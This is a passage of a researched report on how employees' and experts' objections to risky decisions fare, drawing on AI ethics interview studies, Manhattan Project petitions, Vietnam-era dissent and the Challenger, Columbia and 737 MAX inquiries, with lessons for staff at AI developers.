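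Staff may also trust their employer's ethics without knowing what they are. Orr and Davis interviewed 21 AI practitioners in companies, government and universities, in a study discussed in *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022). The practitioners felt sure that their organisations upheld ethical values, though they couldn't recite or describe the ethics codes they knew existed. Many first checked whether something was legal, and some considered ethics "nice to have". Staff who think this way may never form an objection to a lawful release.

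### Which tactics work, and what they cost

Some people do get ethical concerns acted on. For *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 people who promote responsible AI at technology organisations, 16 of whom worked at the same company as two of the researchers. Only eight had this work in their official job descriptions. The researchers identified five challenges and 14 strategies for dealing with them.

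| Challenge | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Colleagues don't know about responsible AI | Speak up when a relevant topic arises; use examples of past failures; build an audience and adapt to it |
| They don't see why it matters to their product | Show its business value; point to existing policies; appeal to values they already hold, such as privacy |
| They see its advocates as opponents | Act as a partner; stress shared goals; avoid the term "responsible AI"; talk through possible consequences |
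| Nobody is sure what the risks are | Ask people with varied expertise; put concerns in short, specific documents |
| Nobody is sure what to do about them | Accept small improvements; use a network of colleagues |

Many of these strategies replace a moral claim with one that the listener already accepts. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead told them that she was there to help them make a better product. She said everyone could support that.

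Jackall saw corporate managers translate moral concerns into practical ones in a similar way, but here the objectors do it themselves. This can work well when the ethical choice also makes the product better. But suppose our engineer argues that customers will distrust a model that breaks into strangers' computers, and the sales team then shows that customers don't mind. She loses the argument, even though the strangers are in as much danger as before. Her colleagues also haven't learned that she thinks the release is wrong, so anyone waiting for someone else to raise a moral objection will stay silent.

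Formal requirements let people object more openly. One advocate interviewed by Duran and colleagues said that a review committee had set a minimum standard that products had to meet before the company could ship them. Another said that policies reduced the need to argue for the work each time. A small minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described compulsory assessments early in development, which could send a sensitive product to a committee for approval. They usually liked this process.

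Timing and presentation also seem to matter. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had better experiences when they reviewed a product at the design stage, before the team had a launch date to defend. In Duran and colleagues' study, one advocate showed executives a table with 50 rows, all marked red for the lowest level of progress. When they told him to improve the results, he told them how much staff and time he would need.

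Advocates who used these tactics described feeling exhausted, particularly when executives praised their work but wouldn't fund it. One said that having requests refused "over and over again" hurt people's self-esteem. Another gave a presentation about customers' needs to an executive who kept treating it as an accusation of racism.

Some advocates understandably saved their energy by working mainly with colleagues who already cared. As a result, the teams that most need to be challenged may be challenged the least.

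Neither study measured whether the tactics worked. The interviewees described their own successes, and nobody compared their products with similar ones that had no advocate. An advocate may credit a friendly conversation for a design change that the team had already planned. A company could test whether the tactics work by randomly choosing which products get an early ethics review, then counting the design changes in each group.

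### Acting together

Employees who can't persuade managers alone sometimes act together. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, searched news archives and other sources for collective action in the technology industry. They found more than 300 cases between 2010 and 2020, of which 25 involved AI. Ten of these 25 were protests against specific corporate contracts. Others concerned the workers' own pay or conditions, which this report doesn't count as moral objections.

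Nedzhvetskaya and Tan distinguish three reasons workers gave for why they should have a say. Some said that the AI system harmed them, as when delivery drivers protested against software that set their routes. Others objected to how an employer used the product of their work. A third group claimed to know the system's dangers because they worked closely with it. Our engineer could give the second or third reason, but she couldn't say that the release would harm her more than anyone else.

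Open letters were by far the most common method, used in 19 of the 25 cases. Where Nedzhvetskaya and Tan give a number of participants, it ranges from nine to 5,000, with a median of 290. At Microsoft, 290 people signed one letter, about 0.2% of the company's more than 130,000 staff at the time. As Granovetter's model showed, an executive can't tell from so few signatures whether the other 99.8% disagreed, didn't care, or were waiting for others to sign.

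Some workers' actions were followed by a change in policy, though not always the one they wanted. In June 2020, 250 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel its contract with the Seattle police. According to Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, the company ignored that demand but banned the use of its facial recognition software the next month. Other companies faced the same public pressure over policing then, so we can't tell how much the employees' request contributed. Google published principles for its use of AI after its staff protested for months over a military contract.

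Nedzhvetskaya and Tan warn that principles and formal reviews don't by themselves make a company's decisions independent of its interests. These measures can even help the company avoid a larger change, if staff stop protesting once a review exists. But the advocates described above found written policies useful in later arguments, so future objectors may still be able to cite a principle that a company adopted to calm a protest.

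Acting together doesn't necessarily spread the risk of retaliation. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan name four people at Google and Amazon who were dismissed or retaliated against after criticising their employers, and note that individuals often face the consequences of organising a collective action. A company can dismiss two organisers much more easily than 250 signatories, and everyone who signed will notice the dismissals.

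The archive can't provide a success rate because it includes only actions that became public, and the search covered only English-language news. It would leave out a case where 30 employees privately persuaded a vice-president to drop a project, or one where employees abandoned a letter because too few people would sign.

### Asking staff at AI developers

Interviews with ethics staff at large technology companies are only a rough guide to AI developers, where objectors may worry about catastrophe and may own valuable shares. Mills's report on Anthropic and OpenAI shows that some staff there have this worry, but not what proportion do.

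An independent survey could ask staff whether in the past year they had seen a reason to delay a release, whom they told, whether they received reasons in reply, and whether anything changed. It should include former staff and report how many people refused to answer. The answers would help show at which stage objections fail.

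## Scientists and officials who objected to weapons and war: the documentary record

Unlike survey researchers, historians of government work from dated letters, memos and minutes, which sometimes show who held an objection on a given day and whether that person passed it on. The records are especially good for three American decisions: to drop the atomic bomb in 1945, to develop the hydrogen bomb in 1950, and to fight in Vietnam in 1965.

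### A silent departure from Los Alamos

Many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany would not. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the project's Los Alamos weapons laboratory, asked to leave and left by the end of the year. In his memoir, excerpted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he recalls a "disagreeable shock" in March 1944, when he was living in a house that General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, often visited. According to Rotblat, Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union.

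Rotblat agreed not to tell colleagues why he was leaving, and said instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Milgram's participants often stopped after seeing a peer refuse, but Rotblat's colleagues couldn't see that he had refused. Byers (2002) writes in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* that few others at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue. The physicist Richard Feynman later told the BBC that in the race to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

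In March 1945 the under secretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves replied that he had heard no rumours of it. Rotblat had left the project about three months earlier, and scientists in Chicago had been discussing the bomb's consequences since 1944.

### A report that came after the recommendation

The scientists at Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory had largely solved their main problems and so had more time to think. The Army ordered the laboratory's younger staff to meet only in twos and threes. One of them, John Simpson, later recalled that he hadn't known his seniors were already exploring the same questions.

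Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the project, tried to go straight to President Roosevelt. In March 1945 he wrote a memo warning that an enemy could smuggle atomic bombs into American cities, and Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard. Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then took the memo to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union more manageable. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Byrnes refused to share the memo with the new president, Harry Truman.

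The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had meanwhile set up an Interim Committee to advise on atomic energy. On 1 June it agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Byers reports that historians believe Byrnes, a committee member, saw Truman later that day and that Truman then made his decision. Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, had attended the committee's meeting on 31 May. He told his senior staff that the committee existed, but apparently not that it would recommend immediate use.

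Seven of the Chicago scientists, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, finished a report to Stimson on 11 June. They were trying to influence a recommendation the committee had made ten days earlier.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan mainly because of its consequences. It said that other countries could build their own bombs within a few years, that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Even if an agreement was hopeless, the report argued, the United States would do better to keep the bomb hidden and increase its lead, because using it would start the race early.

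According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was away. In a covering memo, Compton claimed that the report had left out two considerations, one of them the lives that would be lost in a longer war. Byers points out that this was wrong, since Franck and his colleagues had explicitly weighed saving American lives. She thinks Compton meant to weaken the report's effect. But Compton also urged Stimson to study the report, according to the National Security Archive (2005), a research institute that has published many of the papers.

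Compton then helped to judge the report. He served with Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence on a Scientific Panel that gave its advice on 16 June. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) told the government that their fellow scientists were divided, and that some wanted only a technical demonstration. But the panel could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Interim Committee agreed with the panel on 21 June, according to a history published by OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department. On 26 June Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, summarised the Franck Report's basic arguments for him.

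The scientists' case therefore reached Stimson about six weeks before Hiroshima, at least in summary, and failed because other arguments outweighed it. It is less clear that anyone weighed it fairly. The panel gave a reason for rejecting the demonstration, but didn't address the argument for keeping the bomb hidden. Its advice was top secret, so most of the scientists it answered couldn't read it or reply. One of the panel's four members had also written the sceptical covering memo.

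### A secret ballot and a petition

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who directed the laboratory's Chicago section, to find out what its scientists wanted. Section chiefs showed their groups five options, and each member put the number of their choice in an envelope. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the groups he polled.

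| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
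| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The poll probably took place on Thursday 12 July. Daniels's memo, as transcribed, gives the date as Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday, and Ptak (2008) puts the poll before the first bomb test on 16 July.

Both supporters of using the bomb and opponents of an immediate attack could cite the vote accurately. Only 19 of the 150 wanted to rule out military use in that war, but 127 voted for something other than an immediate attack. The most popular option was also vague, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean a bomb over an empty bay or over a city. It might even describe the bombing of Hiroshima, followed by three days in which Japan could have surrendered before the bombing of Nagasaki. An AI developer that polled its staff about a "limited release" could get an equally ambiguous answer.

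Szilard was also collecting signatures for a petition. The early version, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (reproduced by Atomicarchive.com), asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in that phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) told colleagues at other sites that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". He admitted that its chance of influencing events might be small, but he wanted scientists to go on record. He wrote that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, even though those Germans would have risked their lives by doing so.

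Szilard then softened the petition to win more support. The new version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman on 17 July not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. It has 70 names, only 11 more than the earlier version.

Secrecy limited the number of signatures on the petition. Many people on the project didn't know they were building a bomb. At Oak Ridge, a project site in Tennessee, the petition spread quickly until the military stopped it on the grounds that it implied the bomb was ready. At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller planned to circulate it, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. A month earlier, Oppenheimer had signed the Scientific Panel's advice, in which the panel claimed no special competence in political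 and military questions but still recommended military use.

Groves insisted that Szilard's petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Kenneth Nichols, an Army officer on the project, who passed it to Groves. Groves didn't send it to Stimson's office until August, after the order to drop the bomb had gone out on 25 July. An assistant filed the petition as secret, and according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Groves had forwarded it as the rules required, and nobody had to give Szilard a reason for rejecting it.

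Szilard had assured colleagues that they could sign the petition without risking life or liberty. Two later government lists sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and often give the date a signer's job on the project ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. After the war, Groves looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard, and asked Churchill's scientific adviser whether Szilard had given the British secret information. Few signers kept working on weapons. Some couldn't get security clearance and others still objected to the work, so the number who left doesn't measure how many the government punished.

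### Whether an earlier petition would have mattered

Historians disagree about whether Truman was making a choice that a petition could have changed, so it is unclear whether Groves's delay affected the outcome. The National Security Archive sets out the main positions. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that Truman made a real decision between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein argues that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. If Bernstein is right, the petition could have raised a question that nobody close to Truman was asking, or Truman could have quickly dismissed it.

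Truman might also have replied that he was already doing most of what the petition asked. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China published terms of surrender, and Japan didn't accept them. Szilard could have answered that the terms weren't detailed enough, because they didn't say whether the emperor would keep his throne. But Szilard had softened the petition, which made it easier for Truman to agree with it and still drop the bomb.

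Better access didn't help Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee. On 27 June he wrote a memo proposing that the United States warn Japan before using the bomb. Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard raised this with Truman, who said he had already examined the matter, but Bernstein notes that Bard later denied meeting Truman, and White House appointment logs support the denial. Stimson did get one change, persuading Truman to remove Kyoto, Japan's old capital, from the list of targets. As secretary of war, he could speak to the president in person, and he was asking for a different target within the same plan.

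Some scientists supported using the bomb for moral reasons. Compton and colleagues wrote of an "obligation to our nation" to save American lives, and said they leaned towards the view that using the bomb would help prevent later wars. Franck's group shared that aim but predicted that using the bomb would make later wars more likely.

Whether the objectors were right about Japan is still disputed. Byers quotes a 1946 US government survey that concluded Japan would in all probability have surrendered before 1 November 1945 without the bombs or an invasion. But in an intercepted cable from July 1945, Japan's foreign minister rejected unconditional surrender.

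### The hydrogen bomb: objectors whom the president heard

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. In response, some American scientists and politicians called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and Fermi was a member.

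Eight of the nine members of the US Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee met at the end of October 1949, and all eight opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They had technical doubts, since nobody yet knew how to make the weapon work, but they also objected on moral grounds. Six of them wrote that the United States should never build it, because it might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil in any light and suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

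Three of the five commissioners also opposed going ahead. Truman received the advice in November and asked the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, for a recommendation. They met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal began to explain his misgivings. Truman asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb, was told that they could, and decided to go ahead.

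These objectors had an official role, near unanimity and a route to the president, but they could only advise. With his question, Truman also changed the subject from whether the weapon was wrong to whether someone else would build it. Falk and colleagues studied the same excuse with mice, though it's a better argument here because a Soviet monopoly on the weapon could have been very dangerous. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, later argued that the United States could have waited safely and still caught up if the Soviet Union went first. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. York and Sakharov could both be right, since waiting might have been safe even if it didn't persuade Stalin to wait.

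Oppenheimer and Fermi advised the government on both the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb. Officials followed their advice in 1945, when it supported what the Interim Committee had already recommended, and overruled it in 1950. Two decisions don't prove much, but they are a reason not to measure an adviser's influence by how often leaders follow his advice. In 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges.

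### Vietnam: dissenters whom everyone made welcome

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, as American involvement in Vietnam grew into a war. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he asked where the experts and doubters had been.

The State Department had already lost its best China specialists after the communist victory in China in 1949, when Senate committees attacked diplomats who had reported critically on the losing side. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2021), these specialists would have known about the long enmity between China and Vietnam. The diplomats who remained remembered what had happened to their colleagues, and this inhibited frank reporting from Saigon, as did an ambassador who refused to approve frank cables.

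The remaining specialists lost access as the war became more important. As an issue grew more sensitive, it moved up to cabinet secretaries and presidential assistants, who skimmed briefing papers in the back seats of limousines. In a crisis, officials considered the papers too sensitive even for the specialists to check. Thomson adds that loyal "can-do guys" replaced the experts, who were increasingly pessimistic.

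Some doubters stayed in government, and their colleagues treated them kindly. Thomson thought this domestication of dissent satisfied both the dissenter's wish to stay in the group and everyone else's wish for a clear conscience. Once George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as devil's advocate on Vietnam and occasionally asked him to speak. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, the others could feel that they had heard the case against the war, and the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted his aide Bill Moyers with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he too had felt accepted when his boss called him his "favorite dove".

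The White House also used doubters to calm critics outside government. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his days on public relations. He answered letters and met outraged Quakers and academics, and his own doubts made him good at it. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. An AI developer could check for the same pattern by comparing the hours its safety staff spend reassuring outsiders with the hours they spend on release decisions.

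The effectiveness trap, in which officials stay silent now to keep their influence for later, explains why people who opposed the war said so little. By Thomson's account, it also kept them from resigning, because anyone who left could no longer prevent anything. This reasoning can be sensible on any single occasion, but it applies just as well on the next, so someone can follow it for years without ever objecting. One precaution is to write down early which decision would justify speaking out or leaving, and to show the note to a friend.

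Later research complicates Ball's story. White, in *George Ball's Dissent in the 1960s*, counts 25 meetings on Vietnam that Ball attended with President Kennedy. Ball had warned Kennedy in November 1961 that the United States could end up with 300,000 men there, but he never spoke out like that to Kennedy again. In August 1963 he backed a cable that encouraged South Vietnamese generals to overthrow their president. A year later he helped draft the resolution that let Johnson take any military action he thought necessary. White thinks Ball kept quiet to preserve his influence, which is what Thomson described.

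Ball dissented more vigorously only after Johnson invited him to. On 19 September 1964 Johnson asked him to criticise the arguments of more hawkish advisers, and by 5 October Ball had written a 67-page memo in favour of a negotiated settlement. He gave it to three senior colleagues but not to Johnson, who was busy with an election. Ball recalled that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, treated it "like a poisonous snake". On 24 February 1965 Ball gave the memo to Moyers to pass to Johnson. This was nearly five months after he wrote it and about two weeks after Johnson had approved sustained bombing of North Vietnam. Johnson found it fascinating and asked why he hadn't read it before.

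Playing devil's advocate therefore seems to have led Ball to voice objections he might otherwise have kept to himself. But White also found that Johnson, who wanted one dissenter rather than a faction, became less friendly when Ball sought allies. This supports Thomson, because a lone devil's advocate lets everyone feel they have heard the other side with little fear of losing the argument.

On 21 July 1965, when Johnson's advisers discussed sending 175,000 troops to South Vietnam, Ball told him that the United States would lose. Johnson called a second meeting that afternoon so that Ball could present an alternative. He rejected it, saying that withdrawal would break the word of three presidents and destroy the country's credibility. Ball answered that failing to defeat guerrillas would damage its credibility more. Johnson seems to have weighed Ball's objection rather than ignored it. However,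 he would accept only an alternative that kept South Vietnam from becoming communist, and Ball expected that negotiations would probably leave the communists in control.

Ball also told Johnson that his doubts did not come from thinking the country was in a bad moral position. If he meant it, his objection, the best-known example of domesticated dissent, was mainly strategic. He may instead have chosen arguments he thought Johnson would accept, as many AI ethics staff say they do. The minutes do not show which explanation is true.

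Thomson grants that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or resigned earlier. Ball's access and official role didn't prevent the war, but we can't conclude that they achieved nothing, because we don't know what would have happened without him.

The effectiveness trap also fails to explain people who stay silent after they leave. According to The Foreign Service Journal, McNamara knew by 1967 that the war was unwinnable. He first said he had kept quiet out of respect for Johnson, but he stayed quiet under President Nixon too, when he was running the World Bank and had no government position to protect. Thomson suggested a motive that fits better, which is that people who have taken part in a long series of decisions need those decisions to have been right.

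### What the files contain and what they leave out

Archives let us correct what people say about themselves. Ball later claimed that he had only tinkered with the language of the 1964 resolution, but White found several officials who remembered him as one of its main authors. Letters can also reveal private reasons. Szilard told his colleagues that he expected the petition to have little influence, so it would be unfair to judge it only by whether it stopped the bomb. The dates on the papers also let us separate an objection that officials rejected, like the Franck Report, from one that never reached them in time, like the petition.

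Much of the disagreement was never recorded, or the record didn't survive. A military censor inked out a full sentence of the Franck Report. Daniels had every copy of his poll questions returned and destroyed. Thomson mentions officials who shared their doubts only with their wives or with friends over private drinks. An official might also drop a plan after a colleague objected privately and leave no record of why, so archives probably make objections look less successful than they were.

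Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, heard about Szilard's petition and thought it was a good idea, but she believed the military had already decided to use the bomb. She is not among the 70 people who signed the petition or the 150 who voted in the poll, because nobody circulated the petition at Los Alamos and Daniels polled only scientists in Chicago.

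## Engineers overruled before accidents: what official inquiries found

Accident investigators can recover some of what archives lose, because they can question witnesses within weeks. Official investigations examined how warnings had failed before the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and before two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Most of the warnings were technical, but an engineer who says a launch should wait because the crew could die is also making a moral objection.

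### The night before Challenger

Two solid rocket boosters helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them from steel segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings. Hot gas escaping through a joint could destroy the shuttle. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama oversaw Thiokol's work.

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. Cold rubber is stiffer and seals more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. On the coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), soot had blown past the first ring. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Thiokol staff suggested in a call that afternoon that the launch wait until noon or later. That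 evening, 34 people at three sites joined a teleconference, where Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

The Marshall managers disliked this. George Hardy said he was "appalled" but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, pointed out that the shuttle had flown 24 times with no minimum joint temperature, and that a new 53°F rule might ground it until April. Someone else noted that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. When people on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't.

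Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, Thompson with a sketch and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second ring would hold if the first failed.

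Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Thiokol had muted its line during the break, so people at the other two sites didn't know that its engineers still objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers' objection, and nobody then told the officials who controlled the launch. Four senior NASA officials, including the launch director, told the Rogers Commission they had never heard of it. The launch director said that if he had known, he would have waited until the temperature reached 53°F. Mulloy said he had treated the objection as a matter for his own level of management and thought Thiokol had resolved it. The commission also found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the teleconference.

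### Who had to prove what

Boisjoly told the commission that he would never deny managers the right to decide after hearing an engineer. Thiokol's managers heard him and gave reasons that addressed his claim. He objected to the standard of proof they applied.

Before a launch, a contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready. Lund testified that on that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He and his colleagues looked for proof that the motor would fail, couldn't find it, and changed their recommendation. Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, remarked that Boisjoly could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them held in the cold the next morning.

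Suppose the evidence puts the chance of losing the crew between 2% and 30%. The shuttle stays on the ground if someone must show that the risk is below 1% before it can launch, but it flies if someone must show that failure is more likely than not before the launch can be stopped. Whoever sets the burden of proof therefore decides every case in which the evidence is inconclusive, and with a new technology that may be most cases.

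The engineers had better evidence than they realised. In the Rogers Commission's table of earlier flights, the seals between booster segments show damage or heating on all four launches below 65°F, but on only three of the roughly twenty warmer ones. People on the teleconference compared two flights with soot, at 53°F and 75°F, and left out the many warm flights on which nothing had gone wrong. This made temperature look irrelevant. Four cold flights are a small sample, but the full comparison would have given Boisjoly something like the numbers people were asking him for.

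### Bad managers, or a habit of accepting damage

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's comments had much effect on him. The commission also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct behind the Challenger launch but changed her mind after reading NASA's files in the National Archives, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she argues that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct, and that people made it by following the rules.

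Her explanation is the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs, which happened at NASA in a repeating cycle. When the boosters came back with unexpected damage, engineers treated it as a new danger, looked for the cause, ran tests and calculated that the seals would survive such damage. They then classed it as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again. When it returned safely, they judged the next damage against what they had already accepted.

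The boosters' designers did not expect hot gas to touch the O-rings. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure instead of closing. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and a memo he drafted in 1978 warned of "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to that memo or to a second one a year later. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring.

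More erosion followed in 1984. Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at worst, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA kept flying with a margin of 0.005 inches, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper. Technicians had also raised the air pressure for checking the joints for leaks. The higher pressure probably blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, and after the change more than half of the missions had seal damage between segments. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, but the top officials didn't know it existed, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row.

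Each time a shuttle returned safely, the decision to launch it seemed right. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel May Urge Restructuring NASA Over ‘Russian Roulette’*. A shuttle with a 4% chance of failing on each flight would have about a 38% chance of completing 24 flights in a row, so 24 successes were weak evidence that the seals were safe.

Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody interrupted the cycle. NASA had won funding from Congress by promising frequent, economical flights, so staff were reluctant to stop for months of tests. Senior officials also depended on what the booster group told them, because nobody could check all of the shuttle's 60 million parts. She calls this second problem structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's size and division of labour hide information even when no one is trying to.

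Her claim that nobody broke the rules is debatable. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, testified that the rules required staff to bring critical problems to him. NASA had listed the joint since 1982 as a part whose failure could kill the crew. Mulloy argued in his defence that Thiokol had resolved the matter, so nothing was left to report. Whether he broke a rule depends on whether we accept his judgement of what was critical.

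But Vaughan explains why engineers also recommended flying for years, which a story about reckless managers does not. She reports that all but one of the contractor's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. If she is right, the threat of punishment would have done little, because people who think they are following the rules don't expect punishment. William Rogers, who chaired the commission, similarly said that if the system allowed Marshall's managers to keep quiet, it was "not a good system".

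### Columbia: images that nobody took

In January 2003 a piece of foam insulation broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights too, and those shuttles had returned. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a "pattern of acceptance" throughout the organisation, which tolerated the foam problem without enough engineering evidence to justify it.

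The shuttle stayed in orbit for 16 days, so there was time to look at the wing. Spaceflight Now, which reproduced the board's report, records three separate requests for images of it from NASA engineers or managers. The board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

Engineers' requests for images of the space shuttle Columbia's wing lapsed without anyone deciding that the wing was safe. The manager in charge of the mission team asked colleagues whether anybody had a formal requirement for images. She found none, and NASA withdrew a request that had already reached the military. She hadn't asked the engineers analysing the damage, who did want images. Managers wanted evidence of serious damage before requesting images, but the engineers needed the images to provide that evidence. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email in which he called the refusal borderline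 irresponsible, but he never sent it to the managers.

Columbia broke apart on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, told Congress that bureaucracy had also kept NASA from accepting a government mapping agency's offer of images. But Furniss writes that it is unknown whether images would have changed the outcome.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam", according to Spaceflight Now. The foam explains how the wing broke, but not why NASA kept flying with a known problem or why nobody photographed the wing. The board also concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger disaster, and its members feared a third accident if the agency repaired only the hardware. NASA later set up a technical authority for engineers outside the programme's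 chain of command.

Columbia seems to strongly confirm Vaughan's theory, because the same agency repeated the pattern with a different part. The facts about the foam and the lapsed requests don't depend on her interpretation. The board's agreement with her is weaker evidence than it seems, because she largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

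### The 737 MAX: a product under commercial pressure

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. One crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, false readings from a sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee blamed the Boeing 737 Max crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Investigators traced the failures to Boeing's wish to compete with Airbus and release the plane quickly, according to The Hill's *House report rips Boeing, FAA over mistakes before 737 Max crashes*.

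In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. AirInsight (2020), summarising the committee's findings, writes that Boeing either inadequately addressed or dismissed internal concerns about the software. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the aircraft, urged his superiors to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing continued production, and the first crash came four months later.

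Pierson's warning shows that an accident doesn't necessarily prove the person who predicted trouble right. He was worried about workmanship, while the House investigators concentrated on the software's design. Accident investigators have since disagreed about whether production faults contributed to the second crash. The engineer who asked about the single sensor had identified the actual weakness, but he didn't demand that anyone stop.

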